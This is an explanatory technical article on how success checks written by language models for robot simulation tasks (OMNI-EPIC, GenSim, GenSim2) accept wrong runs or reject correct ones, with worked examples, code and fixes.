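# Success checks that accept wrong behavior in simulation tasks written by language models

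## How a language model writes a task and its success check

Engineers train many robots and game agents in simulation. A physics simulator tracks where every object is and how it moves, and a policy (a neural network or an ordinary program) chooses the agent's actions. Each attempt from start to end is one run. A task also needs a scene, a statement of what the agent should do, a signal to learn from, and a way to tell whether the agent did it. For years people wrote all of this by hand, which was slow. *GENSIM* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical hand-made benchmark at tens to hundreds of tasks. Language models now do much of this writing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, lists building training worlds as one of four roles for such programs.

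A language model that writes a task often also writes its success check, the code that reads the simulator state (exact positions, joint values, velocities and contacts) and returns whether the agent has done the task. This code often tests less than the task description requires. For example, if the description is "stand the cup upright on the shelf" and the check uses only the cup's position, a cup lying on its side counts as success.

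### The parts of a generated task

A good specimen comes from Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, a system in which language models keep inventing new tasks for a simulated robot, write the code for each, and pick the next one according to what the robot has managed so far. A task in this system has these parts:

- The task description, a page or less of plain English covering the scene, what the robot has to do, and usually what counts as success.
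- The scene code, which builds the objects with their sizes, masses, positions and colors.
- A reset function, which puts the robot and the objects back at their starting positions.
- A step function, which advances the physics by one tick and moves anything that moves on its own, such as a sliding platform.
- A reward function, which scores each step so that a learning algorithm can improve the policy.
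- A termination function, which ends the run early, for instance when the robot falls off something.
- The success check, here a function named `get_success`, which returns true or false.

Reset, step, reward and termination follow Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Faldor and colleagues request a success check in addition to these. In AnyTask, which Li and colleagues describe, the model writes the success check before the reward. It also writes a scripted expert, a program that solves the task to produce demonstrations.

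People new to the field tend to confuse the reward function with the success check, since both are code that evaluates how well the robot does. Faldor and colleagues explain that for the task "run forward", the success check would test whether the robot's position along one axis has passed a threshold. The reward function would give credit for forward speed, and perhaps for leg movements that resemble running, because a robot that gets feedback only when it succeeds learns very slowly.

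The prompt that produces this code gives much less guidance on the success check than on object placement or reward. It requires code that "rigorously aligns with the task description", gives detailed rules for placing objects, and specifies that the reward should have dense components between −10 and 10. It has one line about the success check, which states that the function returns a boolean indicating whether the robot completed the task. The model has to infer the rest from the task description and five example tasks, whose checks are short. In one example, the robot has to jump onto a boat, press a button and ride across lava to a target zone, and the check compares the robot's distance from the zone with the zone's radius.

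### One task, from prompt to policy

In one OMNI-EPIC run, a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump had already learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. A language model (Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024) received examples of learned and failed tasks, along with their code, and proposed a bridge with both gaps and moving segments. According to the task description, the robot succeeds "when the robot reaches the end platform".

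The same model then wrote the code. Two platforms, each 3 meters square and half a meter thick, stand 25 meters apart. Between them are six segments, separated by one-meter gaps, that rise and fall by a meter on a two-second cycle. At each step, the reward is +1 if the robot's body is above the level of the platforms and -1 otherwise, plus the robot's speed toward the far platform. A run ends if the body drops below the height of the start platform's center. If the code had crashed, the error message would have gone back to the model, up to five times. A second language model compared the task with similar ones in the archive and classified it as new enough to be worth training on.

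Then came reinforcement learning, about an hour on two graphics processors for each task, starting from the policy that had learned the earlier moving bridge. Then the check:

`self.get_distance_to_object(self.platform_end_id) < self.platform_size[2] / 2`

The left side is the horizontal distance between the robot and the center of the far platform. The right side is half of the third entry in the platform's size, which is its thickness, so the robot must come within 25 centimeters of the center. This looks like a mistake, since using the first entry, the width, would have given 1.5 meters. A robot standing on the platform a meter from its center has reached it in the ordinary sense but fails the check. The check also ignores height.

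The trained policy passed anyway. Training rewarded the robot for approaching the platform's center, which encouraged it to keep going past the edge, so the narrow threshold probably did no harm in this case.

The check's verdict plays no part while the policy is training on the task. It matters afterwards, in four places:

1. It sorts the task into learned or failed.
2. A failed task goes back to a language model, which may change the reward or simplify the scene before the robot trains again. If the robot still fails after a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.
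3. The label in the archive determines how the task appears in later prompts. The task generator receives up to five learned tasks to build on and five failed ones as a warning. After the robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, for example, later tasks about crossing platforms left out the pushing.
4. Only a learned task can lend its policy to a new task as a starting point.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is less open to reward hacking (a policy collecting reward without doing what the designer wanted) because it does not affect how the agent learns. That is true only within a single task. The verdict selects the policies that later training starts from, and in their comparison the median success rate was 63.2 percent with inherited policies and 36.8 percent from scratch. The bridge came back three tasks later, with the same dimensions and a ball to push across. A wrong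 verdict on the bridge could have affected training on many later tasks.

In other systems the verdict falls on single runs rather than on finished policies, and it determines which of them become training data.

### False acceptance and false rejection

Fix a task, and let R be the set of all runs that its scene and robot allow. Let S be the runs in R that the success check accepts, and D the runs in R that fulfil the task description. Then:

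- The false acceptances are the runs in S but not in D, written S \ D. Papers also call them false positives.
- The false rejections are the runs in D but not in S, written D \ S. Papers also call them false negatives.

The check is correct exactly when S = D. The bridge check can make both errors. The run in which the robot parks a meter from the center is in D \ S. A rising segment could also fling the robot over the far platform and off the other side. If the simulator evaluates the check at every step, that run passes when the robot flies over the center, so it is in S \ D.

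A false acceptance labels behavior that nobody asked for as a success and puts it in the archive or the training data. A false rejection in a system like OMNI-EPIC wastes an hour of training on repairing a task that already worked, and steers the generator away from something the robot can do.

"False acceptance rate" can also mean two different things. One is the share of runs not fulfilling the description that the check accepts. The other is the share of accepted runs that do not fulfil the description. Suppose a weak policy produces 1,000 runs, of which 50 fulfil the description, and the check accepts all 50 plus 5 percent of the other 950, which is about 48 runs. The check rejects 95 percent of the failures, which is decent, but nearly half of the runs it accepts are wrong. If the policy instead succeeds in half of its 1,000 runs, the same check accepts 500 good runs and 25 bad ones,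 so less than 5 percent of the accepted runs are wrong. The second rate is the one that should matter to anyone who trains on accepted runs, and it depends on the policy as much as on the check.

### Who settles what the description means

Executing the code shows whether a run is in S, but somebody has to read the description and judge whether the run is in D, and the description usually leaves things out. Li and colleagues list the standard gaps in physical instructions: how far a drawer must open, where exactly an object must end up, and what counts as safe completion. OMNI-EPIC's bridge task has similar gaps. The robot is supposed to cross "as fast as possible", but the description gives no time limit. A robot that crosses every segment slowly and eventually arrives fulfils the description according to the sentence about success, but perhaps not according to the sentence about the task.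 It is also unclear whether one wheel on the edge counts as reaching the platform. The prompt used to generate these descriptions includes an instruction to give exact positions and movements for the objects, but none to define success precisely.

So some runs clearly belong in D, while others are debatable. Let D⁻ be the set of runs that every competent reader of the description would accept, and D⁺ the set that at least one would accept. Any run in S \ D⁺ is then indisputably a false acceptance, and any run in D⁻ \ S is indisputably a false rejection. Runs in D⁺ but not in D⁻ are open to interpretation, but the check still accepts or rejects each one, typically using a threshold that no person chose, such as 25 centimeters for "reaches".

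In the open cases, a person usually judges success from the description and a video. Faldor and colleagues ran a study of this kind, in which 50 participants watched the robot's attempts and judged whether it had completed the task. People can resolve ambiguities that code misses, but Li and colleagues point out that human judgments vary widely without a clear protocol. Li and colleagues' survey cites a test in which three users reviewed 30 tasks generated by GenSim, the system of Wang and colleagues. One user passed 80 percent of the tasks, another 63 percent, and the third 41 percent. These users judged whole tasks rather than single runs, so the spread does not directly measure the ambiguity in D. It does suggest that human review is a weaker guarantee than it sounds unless the reviewers agree beforehand on what they are checking.

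Hand-written benchmarks have the same problem. Li and colleagues analyzed failed episodes from OpenRUA, a setup in which a general coding agent controls robots on existing benchmarks. In about a quarter of the failures, the instruction either omitted the success condition or contradicted it.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

A "success rate" in a paper on generated tasks can mean three rather different things, depending on who fixed S.

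In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the success check as free-form code, so the check can accept any set of runs that a Python function can pick out from the simulator state. The same model also writes the scene and the description. Li and colleagues warn that when one model writes both a program and its check, the program can pass the check even though both are based on a misreading of the task.

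GenSim has the model fill in a fixed format. GPT-4 writes tabletop tasks for Ravens, an existing benchmark built on pushing and on picking and placing. It first writes a description, then code that sets up the objects, the spatial goals and the matching language instructions. Ravens provides the scoring, which runs from 0 to 100 with partial credit. The model can still fill in the wrong goal, and S omits any condition the format can't express, even if the model understood it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their automatic tests of generated tasks. The tests check syntax, runtime errors and whether a demonstration completes, but they don't detect a mismatch between the instruction and the task's behavior. In GenSim2, a later system, a multimodal model writes configurations for a motion planner, which then produces demonstrations. This seems closer to filling in a fixed format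 than to writing free code, though a planner's configuration is not itself a test of success.

Eureka represents the remaining case, in which the model writes only the reward and people supply the measure of success. A language model proposes reward functions as code, the system trains a policy with each, and the model receives training statistics for the next round. Li and colleagues cite Eureka's main result, that the generated rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of tasks. That comparison needs a measure of success separate from both rewards, and Eureka fits this case only if people wrote that measure. If they did, S is fixed before the model writes any rewards. A bad reward can then train a policy that fails S, or one that falls in any gap people left between S and D, but it cannot change S.

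## Which conditions a success check leaves out

A success check that only compares a distance with a radius, like the lava-crossing example in OMNI-EPIC's prompt, can be the only test of a task whose description has five or six requirements, which leaves some of them unchecked.

### The red box and the tray

The task below is a constructed example; no system wrote it. A ramp leads up to a raised platform with open space underneath. A flat tray, 12 cm square, lies on the platform. A red box 4 cm wide starts at the foot of the ramp, a blue box stands near its path, and the robot is an arm with a gripper. The task description is "push the red box up the ramp and leave it in the tray without moving the blue box". This is the success check:

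```python
def get_success(self):
    red = self.get_position(self.red_box_id)
    tray = self.get_position(self.tray_id)
    dx = red[0] - tray[0]
    dy = red[1] - tray[1]
    return (dx**2 + dy**2) ** 0.5 < 0.10
```

Positions are in meters, so the check returns true whenever the red box's center is within 10 cm of the tray's center, measured horizontally. Assume that the simulator evaluates the check at every step and ends the run as a success the first time it returns true. A robot that does the job properly passes. So do these runs:

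- The robot picks up the red box and holds it 20 cm above the tray. The check would reject this if it required the box to rest on the tray and the fingers to exert no force on the box.
- The robot pushes the red box along the floor, past the ramp and under the platform. A condition on height would reject this, for instance that the bottom of the box is within a few millimeters of the tray's surface.
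- The robot keeps pushing, and the box slides across the tray and off the far side. The check needs a limit on the box's speed, and it needs the box to stay put for a while.
- The robot knocks the blue box away on its way up the ramp. The missing condition is that the blue box never moves more than, say, 1 cm from where it started, so the code has to store the starting position.
- The red box comes to rest on the platform beside the tray, 9 cm from the tray's center. Here the check needs a different region, one with the shape and size of the tray.

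The check uses two of the red box's three coordinates and ignores the blue box, the robot and the time. It measures the distance to the tray's current position, so a robot could sweep the tray off the platform and pass if the tray landed near the red box. The robot could also lift the red box over the ramp and set it in the tray. The final state would be correct, but the robot would not have pushed the box up the ramp.

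### How much of the accepted area is tray

The tray covers 12 × 12 = 144 square cm. The check accepts any position within 10 cm of the tray's center, a disc of π × 10² ≈ 314 square cm. The tray's corners are 6√2 ≈ 8.5 cm from its center, so the whole tray fits inside the disc. The other 314 − 144 = 170 square cm, or 54 percent of the accepted area, is outside the tray.

This calculation treats the box as a point. If the 4 cm box's sides are parallel to the tray's, it lies entirely within the tray only when its center is in the middle 8 × 8 cm, which is a fifth of the disc. It misses the tray entirely when its center is more than 8 cm from the tray's center along either axis. The four slices of the disc beyond that distance add up to about 65 square cm, another fifth. In the remaining three-fifths, the box hangs over the edge, and competent readers could disagree about whether it is "in the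 tray".

These are shares of area, and the share of runs that end in each part depends on the policy. A policy that reliably heads for the middle of the tray will rarely stop outside it, but one that stalls at the edge may do so most of the time.

A radius of 6 cm would work better for this box, because it includes every position where the box is fully inside and none where its center is off the tray. For a box 1 cm wide, it would be too strict near the corners. The right threshold depends on the sizes of both objects, and the 10 cm in the code is unrelated to either. A more direct test would require `abs(dx)` and `abs(dy)` each to be less than half the tray's width minus half the box's width, with both distances measured along the tray's sides. No radius fixes the vertical problem. The calculation ignores height, so the check accepts a box at any distance directly above or below the disc.

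### Four causes of false acceptance

The failures in the tray example fall under four causes classified in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A check can omit a condition, read a proxy signal, accept too large a region, or return a result before the scene settles. The best-documented cases come from hand-written benchmark checks, so the problem isn't limited to checks written by language models.

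The blue box is clearly a missing condition, since the description mentions it and the code does not. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, found real cases while comparing a robot policy with faster approximations of it. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. A faster version knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, the bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the check counted a success. Chen and colleagues then added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin shortly before the bottle fell. The faster version's success rate dropped from 28 to 22 percent, while the original policy stayed at 24. In another task, the robot had to take a drink out of a fridge, and the check accepted a carton that the robot dropped on the way out. Requiring a controlled removal cut one faster version's success rate from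 19 to 9 percent and the original's from 35 to 31, so the same omission can inflate one policy's success rate far more than another's.

A proxy signal is a quantity that usually, but not always, indicates whether the condition holds. Suppose someone repairs the tray check by requiring an open gripper, and the code tests for this by reading the last command sent to the gripper. The command changes instantly but the fingers take time to move, so on the first physics step after the command, the check returns true while the box is still between the fingers, 20 cm above the tray. Checks in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark also read the command, and they treat any value above 0.8 as a release. Song and colleagues got one of them to accept a computer mouse that was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand where it belonged.

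A check that reads contacts is better than one that reads commands, but it can still accept wrong behavior. In the same benchmark, the simulator reported contact points between bodies up to 2 cm apart, so a check could count a bell as pressed when the robot hadn't touched it. The force between two bodies is closer to what people mean by touching or holding.

The disc around the tray covers too large a region, and so does a rule that counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. The size of the region can also change which policy looks better. Chen and colleagues varied the sideways tolerance in a task that involves scanning an object. At 25 mm, the original policy succeeded in 31 percent of runs and a faster version in 36 percent. At 50 mm, the original succeeded in 58 percent and the faster version in 50 percent. The instruction gives no tolerance, so it can't settle which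 comparison is right.

A check can also apply the right conditions too early. In one RoboTwin task, a stack of three blocks passes the check and is already falling 60 milliseconds later, but by then the benchmark has recorded a success. *SEES* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its system uses success functions written by a language model and confirms success only after three consecutive positive states.

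How much it helps to require three passes in a row depends on how often the check runs. Suppose it runs 20 times a second and the robot pushes the red box straight across the 20 cm disc at 25 cm per second. The box is inside for 0.8 seconds, or about 16 evaluations, so it easily passes three in a row. Requiring a full second inside would reject this run, but it would accept a box moving at 15 cm per second, which takes 1.3 seconds to cross. A speed limit would reject that box. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hand-written benchmark, limits the speed of placed objects to 8 cm per second and also limits their rotation. A speed limit alone could still accept an object tossed straight up, which is motionless for an instant at the top, so the tray check needs both the speed limit and the waiting time.

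These causes need different repairs. The programmer has to add a missing condition, and has to delay a check that declares success too early. When a check uses a proxy signal or an oversized region, the condition already exists in some form, and the programmer has to replace the measured quantity or the boundary. Adding more conditions does not remove a bad proxy.

### What one state can't show

Most of the repaired checks so far still test the scene at only one moment. For some task descriptions, such a check can't verify that the task was done as described, however many conditions it has.

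A check that computes its verdict only from the final simulator state must give the same verdict to any two runs that end in the same state. If one run fulfils the description and the other does not, the check is wrong about one of them. In the notation used earlier, if a run in D and a run outside D share a final state, no such check can make S equal to D. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behavior, also notes that a run can satisfy a benchmark check's final-state condition exactly and still fail the task.

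A task in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) requires the robot to pull a drawer outward and then return it to its initial opening. Because the drawer ends where it began, a check on only its final position would accept a robot that never moved.

A success check that runs at every step still evaluates each state separately and stores nothing about earlier ones, so it can't verify conditions that depend on them. The task description determines what the check would need to store.

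In the task "shake the bottle", a single simulator state can show that the bottle is moving, because the state includes velocities, but not whether it is going back and forth or just on its way to the shelf. The code has to count how often the bottle reverses direction while the gripper holds it and measure how far it travels between reversals. A reasonable rule might be four reversals at least 5 cm apart, though someone has to choose those numbers. RoboGen, a system in which language models propose tasks and write the training signal for them, also had trouble with repeated motions.

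When an instruction uses words such as "first", "then" or "before", the success check has to record which stages have happened. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan household tasks, gives the example that all the dishes should be clean before anyone cooks. Clean dishes and a cooked meal at the end are consistent with either order. In *ManipScope*, Li and colleagues handle order with latches, variables that the code sets once and never clears. For the instruction to press a bell and then a stapler, the check sets a latch when the gripper reaches the bell and only then starts checking the stapler. For a task in which the robot puts a tea box in a basket and then rings a bell, the check also requires the tea box to be in the basket at the moment of success, because the robot could set the latch and then take the box out on its way to the bell. Another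 check stores the greatest height that a pot has reached, because the pot's final position on its pad doesn't show whether the robot lifted it there.

Restraint is the hardest of the three conditions to check from the final state. Comparing the box's starting and final positions can show that the robot knocked the blue box away, but not that it shoved the box aside and then put it back. "Without touching" is stricter still, since a light touch may not move the box at all. The code has to check for violations at every step and record the first one.

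Several recent benchmarks check for more than task completion. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which describes a method for robots that drive and reach at the same time, counts a run as successful only if the gripper finishes the run within 4 cm and 20 degrees of its target, with no collision along the way. *MANIGUARD* (2026) records task completion and safety violations separately, so a run can be an "unsafe success". Separate records make sense when the safety rule comes from outside the task description. But in the tray task, leaving the blue box alone is part of the description, so a run that moves it has failed.

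Temporal logic offers a compact way to write such requirements. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, use a version for finite runs, in which □p means that p holds at every step, ◇p that p holds now or at some later step, and p U q that p holds until q becomes true. Their rule for a stable grasp is:

□(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased))

The formula means that whenever the gripper grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until the release. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads one step at a time and moves between a few states. A grasp moves the automaton into a state where it normally stays until the release. If the object slips first, the automaton moves to a rejecting state and stays there whatever the robot does afterwards. Huang and colleagues add a way to reset it so that they can count repeated violations, but a success check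 for the blue box needs only the permanent rejection.

The tray task could read:

□¬BlueMoved ∧ ◇(PushedOnRamp ∧ ◇□InTray)

The last part, ◇□InTray, means that from some step onward the box is in the tray until the run ends. On a finite run this is weaker than it looks, because it is true whenever the box is in the tray at the very last step. If the simulator stops the run at the first success, the last step may be the one in which the box slides past. The formula needs help from a counter, which ordinary code can supply:

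```python
def start_record(self):      # reset runs this
    self.blue_start = self.get_position(self.blue_box_id)
    self.blue_moved = False
    self.pushed_on_ramp = False
    self.steps_at_rest = 0

def update_record(self):     # step runs this
    blue = self.get_position(self.blue_box_id)
    if distance(blue, self.blue_start) > 0.01:
        self.blue_moved = True
    if self.robot_pushes_red_box_on_ramp():
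        self.pushed_on_ramp = True
    if self.red_box_rests_in_tray():
        self.steps_at_rest += 1
    else:
        self.steps_at_rest = 0

def get_success(self):
    return (self.pushed_on_ramp
            and not self.blue_moved
            and self.steps_at_rest >= self.steps_per_second)
```

This version of `red_box_rests_in_tray` would test the box's height and speed, and whether the box is inside the square region, touching the tray, and free of force from the fingers. It would reject all five runs from the list, but it would still accept a run in which the robot pushes the box once at the foot of the ramp and then carries it the rest of the way. To reject that run, the check would have to track the box along the whole slope.

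Generated code can keep such records too. OMNI-EPIC's format already has reset and step functions where a model could put these lines. *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) builds timing into the task generator itself, which turns laboratory protocols into simulated tasks. A language-model agent writes the success conditions from a fixed library, and they can cover delays, external triggers and interactions that must not happen too soon. Such a library makes the model more likely to express an order or a waiting time, but the model still has to infer from the description that one is needed.

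### What added conditions cost

Adding a condition to a success check can only shrink the set of runs it accepts. This may remove false acceptances, but it may also add false rejections. It adds no false rejections exactly when every run that fulfils the task description and passed the old check also meets the new condition. Requiring the box to be at the height of the tray, within a sensible tolerance, meets this standard, but requiring the box's sides to be parallel to the tray's does not, because the description doesn't specify an angle.

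A check with the right condition can still give wrong results if its tolerance is too tight or too loose. Simulated objects often shift slightly as they settle at the start of a run. If the tray check required the blue box to stay exactly where it began, a shift of a tenth of a millimeter would fail every run. *ManipScope* lets reference objects move by up to 5 cm, which avoids that problem but would accept a blue box that the robot had pushed 4 cm to the side.

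Wrong rejections also add up across conditions. If six conditions each wrongly reject 2 percent of good runs, independently of one another, the check rejects about 11 percent of good runs (1 − 0.98⁶).

In a task where the robot has to pick up a shoe and place it on a mat, Chen and colleagues found that the hand-written check also required the toe to point left, as it did in the scripted demonstrations. The original policy sometimes put the shoe down facing right, which satisfied the instruction but failed the check. When Chen and colleagues accepted both directions, the original policy's success rate rose from 65 to 74 percent, while a faster version's rose only from 68 to 69 percent. Unstated requirements like this are the fifth cause in Song and colleagues' classification, and they produce only false rejections.

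Proxy signals can also cause a check to reject correct behavior. In another RoboTwin task, the cup is on its coaster and the arm has moved away, but the check still returns failure because the last gripper command was 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8. Using the measured force instead of the command would fix both this error and the opposite one, where the check passes while the gripper still holds the mouse.

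When a check waits for the scene to settle, faults in the simulator can change its verdict. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines cases in which RoboTwin's physics throws objects out of thin-walled containers. In a stress test with a can at 300 resting poses inside a basket, the simulator threw the can out 91 percent of the time. A check that required the can to stay at rest for a second would then fail a robot that had placed it correctly. It's arguable whether such a run fulfils the task description, since the can is no longer in the basket, but training on that verdict would teach the robot to avoid a correct placement.

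*OpenRUA* (2026) gives some idea of how often excess requirements matter on existing benchmarks. The instruction and the check disagreed in about a quarter of its 413 failures. In 79 of them, the agent completed and verified its own reading of the instruction, but the check required a quantity or region that the instruction left out. The agent had no way to observe some of those quantities, such as the exact boundaries of a target region. In another 19, the check contradicted the instruction. OpenRUA's developers classified the failures by reading transcripts from a single model, and five of the 79 may instead have failed because the agent left a drawer slightly open. They looked only at failures, so the count can't show how often the same checks accepted a wrong run.

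## Tasks defined by target positions or a fixed list of criteria

The counters and latches in the repaired tray check require free-form code. In GenSim, GPT-4 instead fills in the fields of a goal, and a human-written scoring function shared by all tasks computes the result. This prevents GPT-4 from making mistakes in the distance formula, but the goal has no fields for most of the conditions that the tray check was missing.

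### How GenSim scores a goal

The last part of the tray task, leaving the red box in the tray, would take one goal:

```python
self.add_goal(
    objs=[red_box],           # what to move
    targ_poses=[tray_pose],   # where it should end up
    matches=np.ones((1, 1)),  # which object may go to which target
    metric='pose',            # 'pose' or 'zone'
    params=None,              # the zones, if the metric is 'zone'
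    replace=False,            # may objects share a target?
    rotations=True,           # may the gripper turn?
    step_max_reward=1)        # this goal's share of the total score
```

A pose is an object's position and orientation. Under the "pose" metric, an object counts as placed if it is within 1 cm of its target horizontally, or within 5 cm if the instruction template contains the word "bowl". The metric ignores height. If the goal includes the object's symmetry, the object's rotation about the vertical axis must also be within 15 degrees of the target.

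For the tray, the metric is very strict horizontally. The 4 cm box lies fully inside the tray when its center is anywhere in the middle 64 square cm, but the metric accepts only about 3 of those. A robot that sets the box down neatly but 2 cm off center fails. The metric doesn't check height, so a box resting on another object in the tray would pass. But the box can't pass while it hangs from the gripper, because each step in GenSim is a complete pick-and-place motion and scoring happens afterwards.

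The "zone" metric samples points throughout the object, 2 cm apart, and gives credit for the share of them inside a rectangle. This is closer to what "in the tray" means, although the metric has an upper height limit of 30 cm and no lower one. A goal is finished when its score is within 0.01 of its maximum, so goals worth less need a smaller share of the points inside. If a task has a single goal worth 1, the share must be above 99 percent, but if it has ten goals worth 0.1 each, the share for each goal only has to be above 90 percent.

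Under "pose", the objects in a goal share its reward equally, so a robot that places two of four blocks earns half of that reward. The rewards for all the goals normally add up to 1, which corresponds to 100 on the Ravens scale. At each step, the reward function checks only the first unfinished goal. Once that goal is complete, the function adds its reward to the score and never checks it again. A run can therefore still score 100 if a later motion sweeps a block from a completed goal off the table.

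The list doesn't enforce an order either. Suppose the goals are to put a cylinder on a pallet and then a block, but the robot places the block first and earns nothing for it yet. Placing the cylinder then completes the first goal. After the robot's next motion, the function detects that the block is already in position and awards the rest of the reward.

### A pyramid in the wrong order

In one of the generated tasks that Wang and colleagues print, the robot has to build a pyramid of blocks in each of four zones, "with the sequence red, blue, green, and yellow from bottom to top". There are four blocks of each color, so every zone gets one of each. The code lists six positions for a three-layer pyramid, then assigns one color to each of the first four. Red, blue and green go side by side on the bottom layer, yellow goes on top of red and blue, and the remaining two positions stay empty.

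A run that builds exactly this scores 100. A robot that stacked the colors from bottom to top in every zone would score at most 25, and only if each tower stood where the red block belongs. It isn't clear that any run fulfils this description, since four blocks in four layers make a column, not a pyramid. If none does, D is empty and every accepted run is a false acceptance.

GPT-4 chose the wrong targets, but the right ones would not have solved the problem. For each column, the four goals would need targets at the same horizontal position but different heights. The score ignores height, so a robot could build every column upside down, with yellow at the bottom, and still pass. The red goal would be complete after the sixteenth block, and three harmless extra motions would complete the others within the task's limit of 20 steps.

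The format also has no field for stating that something must not happen. Another description asks the robot to sort nine colored blocks onto three pallets and to steer around some small blocks "without knocking them over". The nearest substitute for that condition is to include the small blocks in the same goal as the colored ones, with their starting positions as targets. The run would then lose points if a small block ended up 3 cm away, but it would still get the full score if the robot knocked one across the table and put it back.

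### What the automatic filters test

GenSim puts each generated task through a series of filters. It first checks the syntax by evaluating the code in Python. Then it runs the code, which exposes missing files and out-of-range indices. After that, a scripted expert has to complete the task in simulation and collect the full reward.

The expert works from the same list of goals as the scoring function. It takes the first unfinished goal, skips any object that already matches a target, picks up the object that is farthest from its nearest permitted target, and puts it there. It checks for matches with the same function that the score uses. It doesn't use the instruction, so in the pyramid task it tries to build the arrangement in the code and gets 100 if the blocks stay put.

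The filter tests whether the expert, working from the goals that the model wrote, produces a run that meets those same goals. This test doesn't use the task description, so a mistake in turning the description into goals can't make a task fail the filter, provided that the expert can reach the wrong targets. The filter does catch problems such as blocks that are too large to stack and objects that the expert can't see. A completed demonstration is therefore good evidence that the task is physically possible, but it is no evidence that the goals match the description.

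Wang and colleagues found several mismatches of this kind. In one task, the instructions follow the pattern "place the red cylinder on the red stand", but the code tries to stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block. Another task's description includes stacking bowls by size, which the code doesn't implement and the benchmark doesn't support. GPT-4 also wrote descriptions containing concepts, such as "ascending size", that nothing in the code represents. Wang and colleagues' conference slides compare two models on a task with a pallet, a cylinder and a block. A fine-tuned Code Llama left out the pallet, and GPT-4 got the order wrong.

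The next filter does compare the code with the description. GenSim sends both to GPT-4, along with the current list of tasks, and asks whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code does what is described. It requests three answers in parallel and adds the task only if they agree. In one published case, the description asks for L-shaped blocks in a fixed color order from left to right. In one reply, GPT-4 rejected the task as too similar to an existing one without mentioning any error. In another, it noted that the code places the fixtures at random and so doesn't ensure the order.

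The filter needs that second reply, and requiring agreement helps. If each vote independently had a 30 percent chance of catching a mismatch, three votes would catch about 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). But the votes come from one model with one prompt, and the same model wrote the code, so they probably miss many of the same mismatches. Each reply also gives a single True or False for both novelty and correctness, so counting rejections would not show how many mismatches the critic found. Mistakes at this stage can spread, because GenSim uses tasks in the library as examples when it writes new ones, and Wang and colleagues used 100 of them to fine-tune other models.

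GenSim can also train a policy on a single task to see whether the task is learnable. Policies averaged 75.8 percent on a sample of generated tasks, close to the 76.6 percent on hand-written ones. Because the same goals produce the demonstrations and score the policy, this test can miss wrong goals, as the expert filter can. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong wording in an instruction doesn't show up in single-task training, though it might do harm when one policy learns many tasks and must tell them apart by their instructions.

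### The human test

A person does the final check. In the 30-task test mentioned earlier, the three users, who had different amounts of experience in robot simulation, mostly watched a video of the demonstration and checked whether the robot's actions matched the instruction. They usually didn't read the code.

| | Average time per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 12.8 seconds | 80% |
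| User 2 | 5.1 seconds | 63% |
| User 3 | 17.4 seconds | 41% |

The third user may have judged slightly fewer than 30 tasks, since no whole number of tasks out of 30 gives 41 percent. The slowest user was also the strictest, but with only three users that could easily be chance.

The users in the test saw only the expert's demonstrations, and the expert always aims straight for the targets. A half-trained policy does other things, such as knocking over a block it has already placed. The test didn't measure how often GenSim's score accepts those runs, so it can't show that the score accepts wrong behavior between 20 and 59 percent of the time.

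A user could also reject a dull task whose goals are correct, because Wang and colleagues describe the human's job as checking whether a task is meaningful and interesting. The users didn't agree on what a good task is, either. If they judged the same tasks, the first and third must have disagreed about at least 39 percent of them, because their pass rates differ by 39 percentage points.

The relevant rejections here are those where a demonstration earned full reward but visibly didn't follow the instruction. Each is a serious false acceptance by the success check, because the expert uses the same faulty goals in every demonstration it produces for that task. The published pass rates don't separate these cases from other rejections.

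The generated tasks were still useful. In 120 real-robot trials across 12 tasks, a policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks succeeded 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 39.2 percent for one pretrained only on the hand-written tasks. Both policies were also fine-tuned on labeled data from the real setup, which may have corrected some wrong associations between words and motions. Wang and colleagues do not establish how much mismatched instructions hurt performance.

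### GenSim2's criteria

Target positions are an awkward way to describe an open box. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to objects with joints and to tasks with several stages, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it again. Its success conditions come from a fixed list of criteria, such as `articulated_open` or the distance between the gripper and an object. The list covers "open the box" well enough, but not "open the box without dragging it across the table" unless somebody has added a criterion for that. The gripper's distance from an object is also only a proxy for whether the gripper is holding it.

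Unlike GenSim, GenSim2 gets its demonstrations from a motion planner. After a language model has written the task code, the system renders an image of the scene and marks key points on the objects. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, uses these to write constraints on where the gripper must be when it acts on the object, and then the motions just before and after. The planner follows these constraints, not the success criteria. If the model had picked a criterion for a closed box in a task about opening one, the planner would open the box and the run would fail the check. A demonstration can therefore expose a criterion that contradicts the task, but not one that is only too weak, because a correct demonstration would still pass it.

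Hua and colleagues report two rates for generated tasks. The execution rate is the share that run through the whole pipeline without a syntax or runtime error, and the solution rate is the share that the system then solves. They compare GenSim2 with RoboGen on single-motion tasks and on long ones. GenSim2 builds its long tasks either bottom-up, from tasks already in its library, or top-down, by splitting a new task into parts. The last column below divides the solution rate by the execution rate.

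| | Execution rate | Solution rate | Solved, of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single motion | 0.94 | 0.78 | 83% |
| RoboGen, single motion | 0.94 | 0.58 | 62% |
| GenSim2, long, bottom-up | 1.00 | 0.68 | 68% |
| GenSim2, long, top-down with GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 65% |
| GenSim2, long, top-down with o1 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 69% |
| RoboGen, long | 0.76 | 0.43 | 57% |

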